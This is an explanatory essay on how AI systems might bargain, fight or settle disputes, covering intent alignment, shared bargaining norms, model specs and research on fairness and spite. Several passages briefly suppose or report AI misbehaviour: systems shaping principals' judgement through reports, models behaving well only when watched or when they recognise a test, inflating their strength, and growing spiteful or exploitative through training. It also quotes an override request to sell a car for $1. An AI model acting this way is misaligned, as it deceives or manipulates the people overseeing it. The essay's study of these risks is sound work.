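AI systems may also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can prevent one. An early system might be able to run a cyberattack or direct weapons but not to inspect a rival, design a trustworthy successor or foresee how its own reasoning could lead to a fight. Clifton thinks such systems may be little better than people at proving their intentions and keeping promises. The danger depends on how long this gap lasts and how much people let AI systems control in the meantime. A government would reduce it by keeping AI away from its weapons for a few more years.

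Some obstacles to knowing a rival's willingness to fight might never go away. Clifton gives the example of two vast AI civilisations in the far future, whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that predicting it requires resource-intensive simulations. Even then, one side might be unable to verify that the other had disclosed its real information. But rough knowledge will often be enough to reach a deal. When the bargaining range runs from 20 to 80, a party can misjudge its rival's limit by 20 units and still propose a split that both prefer to war. The problem is most serious when the range is narrow.

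### Whether aligned systems need research of their own

Some people expect alignment to solve most of the problem, even if AI systems are not especially good at cooperating. Critch (2020) argued in a forum post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, that work on aligning AI systems generally does little for humanity's survival, and he put more weight on interactions among many systems and people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments what technical research on groups of systems would add once developers could align single ones. He expected that companies and governments would use aligned AI within their existing structures, and that AI systems representing people would deal with each other in markets and democracies. He added that aligned systems might help people negotiate and draft agreements.

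Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make society safer and may hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted developers to make AI systems transparent and visibly fair from the start. He granted that a very well-aligned system might redesign itself this way once it saw the need, but he did not want to depend on that.

Sammy Martin, another participant, gave a more modest reason for the research: studying how current learning agents behave when their interests conflict might reveal a harmful pattern that a particular regulation could prevent. He asked why anyone should rely entirely on alignment when the backup plan was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't recommending relying entirely on alignment, and asked why the backup should matter much more. Martin's argument justifies some research as insurance, but it gives no reason to think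 alignment would fail to prevent conflict.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, thought it possible but "not guaranteed" that any sufficiently capable AI would automatically be good at coordination. She added that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating with one another.

### Asking the principal first

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers a more direct argument for relying on alignment. An intent-aligned system tries to find out what its principal wants, so it should check its understanding whenever it can, especially before an irreversible step such as starting a destructive conflict. For example, before locking in a demand for 60, A would tell its principal that B might already have locked in the same demand, and the principal could decline to take the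 risk.

An aligned system would start a fight that its principal would disown only if two safeguards failed. The system would have to lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants, and consultation would have to fail to catch the mistake. Misunderstandings are easy to imagine. People in a negotiation often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, which is known as the fixed-pie error. A system that learns from their choices might treat this error as a real preference and turn down deals that would help both sides. Its principal could correct this if the system asked in time.

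Consultation may come too late if developers have already locked in a bad design. They might build A so that it cannot open itself to inspection or make promises that others can trust. When a dispute with B arises, A asks its principal, who wants peace, but A has no way to convince B. The developers made the mistake earlier, when they chose a design without thinking about how it would limit later bargaining.

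The principal's own judgement may also suffer. People who rely on AI systems for advice about a rival could gradually come to want things they would have rejected at the start, even if the AI does not intend to manipulate them. Suppose A sends its principal a daily report of everything B might be hiding. After a year, the principal may approve a war that would once have seemed outrageous. A asked for permission, but its reports shaped the principal's answer. It is hard to say how likely this is, because good advisers also change people's minds, and better evidence about B would be a legitimate reason to become more hostile.

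A disaster could also cut a system off from its overseers. If the opening attacks of a war destroy A's communications, A may have to decide whether to retaliate based on what it already believes about its principal's wishes. A misunderstanding that a short conversation would have cleared up could then kill millions of people. Developers can prepare for this by telling the system to do nothing irreversible when it loses contact, but a rival that knows about the rule might gain by cutting the connection first.

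Even when overseers can be reached, events may move too fast for them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that aligned systems acting for different people would pursue their conflicting aims far too quickly for people to settle the disputes. It also claims that only people can run the final process for resolving conflicts, because no AI would have everyone's consent. That seems too strong, since rivals could agree to accept an AI arbitrator, much as companies accept human ones. But speed would still be a problem. If B's principal lets it commit at once and A must wait a day for approval, A will usually have to take whatever B leaves. A's principal may then give A permission in advance, which removes the check.

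A rival system can even exploit the principal's caution. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that intelligent and value-aligned systems can still end in "game-theoretic tragedies", and illustrates this with a cartoon of two self-driving cars. One car asks the other whether its occupant would take back control and pull over if the first car drove up close behind. The other refuses to answer, and the first treats the refusal as a yes and demands that it move aside. A human who can step in may prevent a crash, but a rival that expects the human to give way has more reason to make threats.

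Human oversight may also be hard to combine with a value handshake. Dai observes that a system people can shut down or change seems unable to merge with one that doesn't accept the same control. B can't be sure that the treaty will last if A's principal keeps a veto over the joint successor, but if the principal gives up the veto, nobody can correct a mistake in the treaty. The principals could agree to share control of the successor, but they would then have to bargain over how to share it. Optimists therefore can't assume that the same systems will be able to use both the most powerful forms of cooperation and the strictest forms of consultation.

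### When dedicated work would matter

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, technical work on conflict makes a difference beyond ordinary capability and alignment work only if two conditions hold. First, AI systems must, by default, sometimes fail to avoid materially costly conflict. Second, alignment must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing such conflict.

AI systems would fail to avoid conflict if some of them did not regard conflict as a loss, for instance because of extreme spite, or if they became able to start a war before they were able to avoid one. Alignment would be insufficient if aligned systems could still fight wars their principals would disown, for example because of a locked-in design. It would be unnecessary for reducing conflict if developers could make even a misaligned system less prone to it.

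Developers may be able to keep a system from wanting to harm its rivals without knowing exactly what goals it will acquire. Suppose they train two systems together and keep whichever scores higher. Each system can then win by lowering the other's score, so the training may favour a desire to harm rivals. Developers could remove that pressure by judging each system on its own performance. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that such coarse changes are more likely to last if alignment fails than detailed training in bargaining. The changes would have to take effect before the system starts to behave well in training only because it knows that its developers are watching.

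The examples above show that it is logically possible for both conditions to hold. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since it proves that parties with the right devices can reach an efficient equilibrium but doesn't establish which equilibrium they will reach. The examples don't show that failure is common, however. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects most disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely and how large different conflicts are, and how much dedicated work would reduce them compared with work on alignment. Christiano had made a similar observation about Critch's essay, saying that its unusual conclusions seemed to rest mostly on unusual estimates of various risks.

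Suppose AI systems face 1,000 independent disputes, each of which would end in catastrophe if they failed to settle it. If they settle 99.9 percent of such disputes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. If they settle 99.999 percent, it is about 1 percent. Systems with either success rate could reasonably be called extremely capable at cooperating. With only ten disputes, even the lower rate leaves a risk of about 1 percent, so the risk depends heavily on how many dangerous disputes arise before AI systems can inspect and bind one another.

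## Agreeing on bargaining norms before deployment

AI developers could prevent some dangerous disputes by agreeing on how their powerful systems will bargain before releasing them. In the earlier case where A can use all 100 units and B can use at most 50, A demands 67 and B demands 50 because they follow different rules. If their developers had trained both systems on the same rule, whichever it was, the demands would have been compatible.

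In a 2021 article, Torges argues for agreeing on bargaining norms before deployment and attributes much of the risk of bargaining failure to developers building their systems independently. A system that fails to reach deals in training usually earns a lower reward, so it learns to reach them with counterparts like those it trains with. A rival company's system may not resemble those counterparts. To agree on norms, however, the developers would have to choose a rule, and any rule would favour some parties over others.

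### The choice as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, are choosing between two procedures, X and Y, for settling serious disputes. If both train their systems on X, A gets 60 of the 100 units on average and B gets 40. If both use Y, A gets 40 and B gets 60. Systems trained on different procedures can't complete a negotiation, so they fight and get 20 each.

| | B's developer chooses X | B's developer chooses Y |
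|---|---|---|
| A's developer chooses X | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Both get 20 |
| A's developer chooses Y | Both get 20 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |

Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If the developers choose at the same time and without an agreement, they may well choose different procedures. The game has an equilibrium in which each developer picks its favourite procedure two thirds of the time. Their choices then differ five times out of nine, and each gets about 33 units on average, which is less than the 40 it could have had by accepting the other's favourite.

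The outcome changes if A's developer moves first and locks in X where B's developer can see it. B's developer then gets 40 if it also chooses X and 20 if it doesn't, so it chooses X. This avoids conflict, though A gets 20 units more than it would have if B's developer had moved first. Torges expects a close race to look more like the simultaneous game, because each developer would commit before seeing what the other had done. A developer with a clear lead could set the norm, but it might be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals anyway.

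Developers also release new versions, which gives the disadvantaged side a reason to reopen the question. Suppose both use Y. A's developer could switch to X for one release and accept 20 units instead of 40, hoping that B's developer will follow. If B's developer follows, A recovers the loss in the next release and profits from then on. But B's developer can foresee this and may refuse to switch.

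### Whether ignorance helps

Torges argues that today's developers would find it easier to agree on a norm than their systems would later, because the developers know less about who would gain from each norm. If neither developer can tell whether X or Y would favour its system, each expects about 50 units from either procedure. Both still know that a mismatch would be bad, so they only need to pick the same procedure, which they can do by talking.

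In the opening example, the Nash rule gives each side 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 67 to the side that can use everything and 33 to the other. A developer that thinks its system is equally likely to be on either side expects 50 under both rules. But if both developers are 90 percent sure that A will be the side that can use everything, A's developer expects 63 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B's expects 37. For each developer, the two rules then differ by about 13 units, compared with 17 when the sides are certain.

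Torges also argues that most people care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a larger share of something vast, a bias he thinks AI systems are less likely to have. He cites the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators who don't know the full range of possible deals have good reason to explore it together, while those who do know it start competing for the deal that favours them most. Negotiators who don't know the range may settle for much less than they could have had, and Torges concedes that some ethical views would count this as a tragedy.

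Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the argument some independent support. In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will come to dominate and hold 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. If their chances are even and each cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal could guarantee each of them 5,000. Both would still accept an even split if one side's chance of winning were as high as about 92 percent, so a deal is possible even when the parties have some idea of who would win.

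This result depends on the parties' attitude to risk. A party that values every unit equally would value an even chance of 10,000 about as much as a guaranteed 5,000, so it would gain almost nothing from the deal unless the deal also avoided a damaging fight. This fits Torges's view that people are easier to bring to an agreement than systems that value vast stakes in exact proportion to their size.

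Parties don't stay ignorant of their prospects, however. Forethought points out that a party that becomes confident it can take most of the resources by defecting has a strong reason to defect. Real developers also have some idea of their prospects from the start. A company with far more computing power than its rivals can guess that it would do well under a norm that rewards strength.

Developers who can't tell whom a norm would favour may also not know whether it will work, which is a reason to begin with agreements that are easy to revise. Forethought suggests that parties could give their deals an expiry date or limit them to certain kinds of resources.

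### Compatible systems or one joint system

Torges compares two kinds of agreement. The developers could build separate systems with compatible bargaining features, or they could build one joint system.

Developers of separate systems probably couldn't agree directly on a bargaining rule, because a trained model may contain its rule only implicitly. They would have to agree on things they control, such as the rewards, the training environments and limits on what the models may learn to do. If the systems had separable parts, the developers could also install the same bargaining component in each. But Torges warns that even identical training can produce incompatible rules by chance. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a shared learning algorithm or changed objectives would help much where self-interested companies develop their agents independently. The developers would therefore need a real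 agreement and a way to check the results.

A joint system could come from a shared engineering project or a full merger. If every developer takes part, no AI systems are left to bargain with each other. Torges thinks this would be better for the world, especially in a close race, because it would be harder to back out of and would ease the pressure to race. The developers would still have to bargain over what the system should pursue and how to divide its ownership, but they would do so before any of them had a powerful system to fight with. The project might also speed up AI development. If Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that one dominant system is more dangerous than many, that is another reason to hesitate.

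Transaction costs, the costs of making and keeping an agreement, seem lower for compatible systems than for a joint system. Torges expects developers to find each other easily, since there will be few of them, and he can't tell which kind of agreement would take longer to negotiate. The main difference is in enforcement. In the table above, a developer that abandons the shared procedure gets 20 instead of at least 40, so the agreement is largely self-enforcing. A joint system needs managers and a legal structure that can make two former rivals work together, and these costs rise quickly as more developers join.

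Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged to solve a coordination problem, though they often agree on technical standards. Countries that have built things together have usually done so to share costs or expertise. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project because it couldn't build a bomb alone in time, and European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN because none of them could afford its equipment alone. Torges still expects strong reasons for a joint AI system if there are only a few private developers and they take the stakes seriously.

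Self-enforcement is weaker in practice than in the table. Torges notes that new leaders may value an old agreement differently, or that a developer may back out when the agreement starts to work against it. Cheating within the agreed procedure is probably a bigger problem. Suppose both systems use X, but A's developer trains A to exaggerate its strength, which raises A's share from 60 to 70. A gains as long as nobody notices, so the developers would need ways to inspect each other's systems.

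*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate, gain little by failing to reciprocate themselves, and lose a lot if everyone defects. Bargaining norms fit the last condition well, because everyone loses in a catastrophic conflict. If companies could cheat without being detected, the third and fourth conditions would be much harder to meet.

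### Antitrust law

Competition law limits both kinds of agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar ban. Authorities in both places can also block mergers. Torges leaves open how far these rules would allow such agreements.

A shared emergency procedure for AI systems looks much like an ordinary technical standard. An agreement on how systems should divide commercial gains is riskier, because the same systems may negotiate prices with customers. If two sellers train their agents to hold out for the same share of the gain from every sale, buyers will pay more, and a court might well treat this as price-fixing. *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that even norms that emerge among agents unplanned could create an "AI cartel" that limits consumer choice.

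Companies could reduce the legal risk by confining the agreement to threats and destructive conflict, opening it to every developer and consulting regulators first. A merger of the leading companies would be much harder to defend legally, although Torges thinks a joint system would help most when a few of them are in a close race. Competition law is less of an obstacle for national projects, but he expects rival governments to be far more reluctant to work together.

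### What developers could agree on

The most ambitious item on Torges's list is a common formula for weighing the interests of all parties, with rules for identifying and punishing any system that departs from it. Developers could also agree on something narrower, such as a procedure for high-stakes negotiations.

In a procedure called collaborative game specification, each system reports how it sees the dispute, including the available options and what each outcome is worth. The systems combine their reports into a single model by a method fixed in advance, then apply an agreed rule to it. In the earlier threat example, the two sides could have discovered how far apart their estimates were if they had exchanged reports before B bound itself. Torges compares the procedure to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each side would have a reason to slant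 its report, so the procedure works best when the systems can check each other's reports.

Developers could also share instructions for the overseers who approve or reject a model's actions in practice negotiations during training. If one company's overseers reward a model for refusing an offer of 40 units and another's reward it for accepting, the two models will learn different standards. The shared instructions could, for example, tell overseers to reject any demand a model commits to before finding out what the other side has committed to.

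The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on its own "overseer's manual". According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, that work aims to prevent high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate and can only reason about what the other will do. This is a narrower subject than negotiation in general. The organisation is also drafting policies to propose to AI companies, meant to make safe Pareto improvements more likely.

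Models that follow written instructions could receive common negotiation guidelines. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that such models could make commitments based on values and check whether a deal is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that would enforce it. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles. Even honest agents can make justifiable demands that conflict, so useful guidelines would have to cover what happens in those cases.

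Laboratories could test their systems against each other before release. Torges proposes "interlab" training environments and tournaments, which could reveal incompatible bargaining habits while they are still easy to fix. If two systems fail to settle one in every 1,000 disputes, a test of 1,000 independent trials has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and a test of 3,000 has a 5 percent chance. Laboratories can easily run that many negotiations in software, but the results mean little if the systems recognise the test and behave better than usual.

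### What published rules and standards cover

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these are relevant to bargaining. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a model to work within a scope agreed with its user, which covers how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The model may not deceive or acquire resources without explicit authorisation, and any agents it delegates to must respect the same scope. It should also avoid irreversible side effects, which is a reason not to commit irrevocably to a demand without asking the user. In one example, a model that sells cars should refuse when a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1.

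Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mentions cases where Anthropic's model Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent acting for another, possibly a second copy of Claude. It says Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may treat hostile ones with suspicion. Anthropic expects to later give more detailed guidance on work involving several AI models.

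Rules of this kind could prevent some conflicts. If B knew that A never lied about its strength, one obstacle to a deal would be gone. But the rules deal with honesty and authority, and don't provide a standard of fairness, a policy on threats or a way to resolve incompatible commitments. Two copies of Claude could both be honest and considerate and still each insist on 60 of the 100 units.

More recent documents from OpenAI don't fill the gap. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes to the Model Spec announced in August 2026 concern teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes the spec for the present or up to three months ahead, which is a short horizon for norms meant to govern much more powerful systems. But the same article makes a good case for having such norms,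 arguing that intelligence alone doesn't settle which values to trade off and that people need a public target to coordinate around.

Technical standards for agent communication provide even less guidance. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents describe their abilities and delegate tasks. Developers can use it for negotiation, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that the specification doesn't define negotiation or conflict resolution as such. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found no earlier work that checks whether the content of negotiations over A2A or Anthropic's Model Context Protocol makes strategic sense. Security work on A2A has focused on verifying agents' identities.

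IBM's Agent Communication Protocol goes further, with message types for making, accepting, rejecting and countering proposals, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). Older standards such as FIPA-ACL also covered how agents negotiate, according to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025). But a message format doesn't determine which offers to accept, so A and B can exchange correctly formatted proposals and counterproposals and still end up fighting.

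A US government programme could eventually give developers a place to work on bargaining norms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Bargaining norms could fit under the first, but they aren't among the stated aims.

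### A race to set the norm

If the first developer to release a system can set the norm, developers have a reason to rush, so trying to prevent a commitment race may start another one. Torges raises this concern about a rule requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones, because later developers would adapt to the first system and everyone would want to be first.

The incentive could be strong. In the table, A's developer gets 60 units by leading and 40 by following. If a hurried release added some chance of an accident that left it with nothing, the developer would accept a chance of up to one in three, since two thirds of 60 is 40. If the developers didn't know who would benefit, and expected 52 from leading and 48 from following, the limit would drop to about 8 percent. That would weaken the race but might not end it.

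Developers could go further by removing the leader's advantage. If the leader had to pay the follower 10 units, each would get 50 whichever procedure they used. They could also toss a coin between X and Y before either had committed to anything. Companies can put such a deal in an enforceable contract, but rival governments have no court to enforce one. Torges suggests using existing bodies, such as the Partnership on AI or the international standards organisations, where developers can negotiate over several issues at once, so that a party that loses on one can gain on another.

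A regulator could test every system, old and new, against the same varied set of bargaining styles, so that the first system released didn't become the standard for the rest. Developers could also train their systems to adapt to whatever norm they encounter. This would prevent many conflicts, but it would also reward whoever had set the most demanding norm first.

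## Training AI systems to handle different standards of fairness

If developers don't agree on a standard of fairness before deployment, each can still train its own system to bargain with systems that use a different one. The aim is a system that reaches agreement with them without becoming easy to exploit.

### Agents with different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied the problem with small learning agents. One of its games is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players get nothing unless they choose the same concert. Bach gives the first player 4 points and the second 1, while Stravinsky gives each of them 2. Someone who wants the highest total picks Bach, and someone who cares most about the worse-off player picks Stravinsky. A fair coin toss between the two gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average,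 which is the best result under the Nash rule. These three reasonable principles therefore lead to different choices, whereas in a symmetric game every impartial principle would lead to the coin toss.

In a second game, two players move around a grid that holds two coins. They must reach the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only one of them can collect the "disagreement coin". Always collecting the cooperation coin produces the highest total but favours one player. For a more equal result, that player must sometimes let the other take a disagreement coin without retaliating.

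Most of the agents played a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a fixed norm and punishing departures from it. Some followed a utilitarian norm, which maximises total reward. Others followed an inequality-averse norm, which subtracts a penalty when rewards are uneven. Stastny and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs and scored the results. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two norms.

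In the prisoner's dilemma and other games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, scores fell a little when both agents had the same norm and a lot when their norms differed. These are the scores from the grid game with two coins, including agents that could switch between norms:

| First agent's norm | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequality-averse | Second agent can use either |
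|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Can use either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with fixed but different norms scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because the norms clash only when the player that objects to inequality is the disadvantaged one. That player takes the extra coins it considers its due, and the utilitarian agent mistakes this for cheating and punishes it. In the opposite arrangement, the disadvantaged player is utilitarian and never asks for extra coins.

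Agents can also learn incompatible norms by accident. Stastny and colleagues trained agents on the concert game using LOLA, a method in which an agent considers how its own moves will change what its counterpart learns. They gave the agents no explicit norm, but different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

### Systems that can change norms

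Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for the agents that could use either norm. Such an agent starts with one norm from a list. If its counterpart seems to be following another norm on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. Replacing one agent in the pair that scored 0.12 with a norm-adaptive agent raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one was replaced. In the concert game, norm-adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

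However, an agent with a longer list of acceptable procedures is easier to exploit. In the previous section's example, X gives A 60 of the 100 units and B 40, and Y does the reverse. If A accepts both and B accepts only Y, they will always end up with Y, so B's developer gains by leaving X off B's list. But if A's developer also leaves Y off A's list, the two systems have no procedure in common and fight. This risk gives both developers some reason to keep their lists long, but each would prefer the other's system to be the flexible one.

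Stastny and colleagues prove that no design can completely eliminate this problem. Suppose A follows X, B follows Y, and A gets more than 40. Then A does better against a follower of Y by insisting on X than by following Y, so followers of Y can be exploited. By the same argument, followers of X can be exploited if B gets more than 40. If neither norm is exploitable, neither side can get more than 40 when the norms clash, and at least 20 of the 100 units are wasted.

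Adapting was easier in these experiments because the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers wrote the list of norms by hand. A real system would have to work out its counterpart's norm from behaviour, and the counterpart might pretend to have a norm that works in its own favour.

### Experiments with language models

Language models learn ideas about fairness from human text, and some are too generous. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that tougher counterparts could exploit their concessions. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite problem after further training. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, turned initially cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial systems. The researchers then adapted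 Advantage Alignment, a method from the same family as LOLA, to train models that cooperate and also resist exploitation.

This brings Stastny's two goals to language models, but the tests use social dilemmas, where it is fairly clear what counts as exploiting someone. That is less clear when two systems hold different but defensible norms. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that case by having agents with opposing ethical frameworks, drawn from philosophical texts, negotiate an allocation that cannot satisfy every framework. Stastny and colleagues had similarly suggested having agents discuss which principles to use. An agent that has just looked up a framework can probably set it aside more easily than one whose training long rewarded it for insisting on its share, so success in such talks would be only modest evidence about agents trained that way.

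*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes that developers can't rely on training alone and should enforce fairness constraints while the system is running. It cites one experiment in which training for reward destroyed the balance between two negotiators, and another in which a better sequence of training tasks nearly restored it. Together these results suggest that training can easily go wrong, but they don't show that it can't work. A constraint also needs a definition of fairness. An equal split is the easiest to write down, but it can ignore what each side needs, as *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found when language models defaulted to it. And if two companies enforce different definitions, their systems will still have different standards of fairness and may fail to agree.

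Other researchers are trying to build agents that adapt faster. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a $150,974 grant for a New York University project on agents that learn a new partner's norms from a few interactions. The researchers use Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, and plan to test the agents against exploitative strategies.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

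A system can also keep its own idea of fairness while accepting many offers that fall short of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a rule for this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). The article *ultimatum game* explains a version in which the system sometimes refuses unfair offers.

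In the dispute over 100 units, suppose B considers an even split fair, but A offers B only 40 and would keep 60. If B always accepts such offers, A gains 10 units by making them. If B always refuses, the two will fight even when their ideas of fairness are only one unit apart. B can instead accept with a probability just under 0.75. At exactly 0.75, A can expect 60 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 50, where 20 is its payoff from a fight. That equals what A would get from an even split, so at a slightly lower probability A does worse by offering 40 than by offering 50.

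B has to refuse worse offers more often. If A demands 70, B accepts just under 60 percent of the time, because at exactly 60 percent A's average payoff would also be 50 (70 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4). For any demand D above 50, B's probability of accepting should be just under 30 ÷ (D − 20).

The rule protects B's bargaining position without requiring B to judge A's motives. Whether A sincerely believes that it deserves 60 or is pretending, it doesn't gain by demanding more than B considers fair. B also punishes a sincere mistake less harshly than it could. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's point that an unfair offer might be an honest error, especially when the situation is complicated.

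However, one in four of these offers leads to a fight. If B accepts with probability 0.75, it expects 40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 35, and the expected total falls from 100 to 85. If fighting is more destructive, B can refuse less often, but the expected loss doesn't shrink. Suppose that a fight leaves each side with −100 instead of 20. B now needs to refuse the offer of 40 only a little more than 6 percent of the time, but each fight destroys 300 units, so the expected loss rises from 15 to about 19. A 6 percent chance of a war that could kill millions of people is still very high.

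The rule also requires B to commit to following its random draw. Once A has made its offer, B does better by accepting 40 than by fighting for an expected 20, even if the draw comes up as a refusal. The threat of refusal works only if A expects B to follow the draw, and it comes too late if A has already locked in its demand.

Yudkowsky's original version doesn't need a lottery. A party may accept less than its fair share if the other side also gets less than the party considers fair. B could accept 40 if A took only 49 and they left the other 11 units unused. This wastes 11 units, compared with an expected 15 under the lottery, and nobody fights. The arrangement works only if both parties can verify that the 11 units stay unused. They will be tempted to divide those units afterwards, and A has less reason to make a fair offer if it expects to get some of them.

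In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets the share that the other side considers fair for it. If A believes in 60/40 and B in 50/50, A gets 50, B gets 40, and only 10 units go to waste. If A insists on X and B on Y, each gets 40, which is the limit in Stastny's proof. But another commenter pointed out that A's share depends only on B's standard. A can therefore adopt a standard that gives B less without reducing its own share, and even a slightly spiteful A would do so. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A loses something with every such cut. The *ultimatum game* article adds that Armstrong had earlier proved a related result, that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

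People refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule would. In one set of results in the same article, people dividing $10 accepted 79 percent of $4 offers but only 45 percent of $3 offers. Someone who offered $3 would keep $7 if it was accepted, so they could expect $3.15 on average, whereas the rule would leave them nearly $5. Refusing more often may make sense if some people are pushovers. Suppose most people accept $3 offers 70 percent of the time, which leaves the proposer an average of $4.90, while pushovers accept 90 percent of the time, which leaves $6.30. If more than one person in 14 is a pushover, offering everyone $3 pays better than offering everyone $5. The right refusal rate therefore depends on whom else the proposer expects to meet, and a developer may not know this when training a system.

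According to the article, nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles of rational choice. The rule also doesn't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky's post assumes that each party already has some standard of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalise the idea, gives each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but that set also has to be chosen somehow. If training leads B to believe it deserves 90 units, the rule will make it refuse reasonable offers.

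### How training could produce spite

A system that follows Yudkowsky's rule sometimes harms both itself and its counterpart, so it can look spiteful, but its reasons are different. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes a desire for revenge and hostility to a particular group. B refuses an offer of 40 because the policy gets it better offers, whereas a spiteful B would welcome A's loss even if it had no effect on future offers.

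Developers can't simply train away every willingness to punish. In a funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that punitiveness can help cooperation in some settings and cause conflict in others, and asks for ways to measure such tendencies. Macé and colleagues agree that researchers still need good tests for spite. One possible test would give a system a chance to harm a rival secretly, at a small loss to itself. Because the harm would be secret, deterrence would give the system no reason to inflict it.

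The clearest way for AI systems to become spiteful is for developers to keep whichever system scores higher. If system A gives up 5 units to destroy 20 of system B's, A's total falls, but A gains 15 units relative to B.

Macé and colleagues describe three other ways training could make a model too ready to fight or retaliate. In games like Chicken, others give way to a player with a reputation for enjoying fights, so training might select for a real taste for fighting. A model that learns from human examples may also copy people who retaliate when it does them no good. The harsh refusals of $3 offers might be an example, if they come from anger rather than a sensible policy. Finally, training may fail to correct an excessive response because the situation that triggers it never occurs. If two agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, neither betrays the other,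 so training never penalises the endless punishment.

Some current methods have features that Macé and colleagues worry about. *SPIRAL* (2025) improves language models' reasoning by having a model play against itself in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media, and harmful behaviour rose along with their success. Neither result demonstrates spite, because a model can learn to win a game or mislead a customer without caring whether anyone else suffers.

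According to its 2025 annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk has tested the link more directly by investigating whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where players divide a fixed total, makes models spiteful more generally. It had not published the results when the review appeared in December 2025. Its published experiments concern a wider problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. These experiments make it plausible that habits from competitive games could spread too, but don't show that they do. Researchers at the Center also helped develop inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

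### Competition without a reward for harm

Developers could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, or score each model on its own results. But rankings are convenient, and researchers often want to know which strategy is best. Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) offers a way to keep rankings. It considers tournaments in which every strategy plays every other and the top scorers win. A participant in such a tournament may gain by submitting a strategy that hurts its opponents, because lowering their scores can raise its own rank.

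His solution is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so it can't improve its rank by hurting an opponent.

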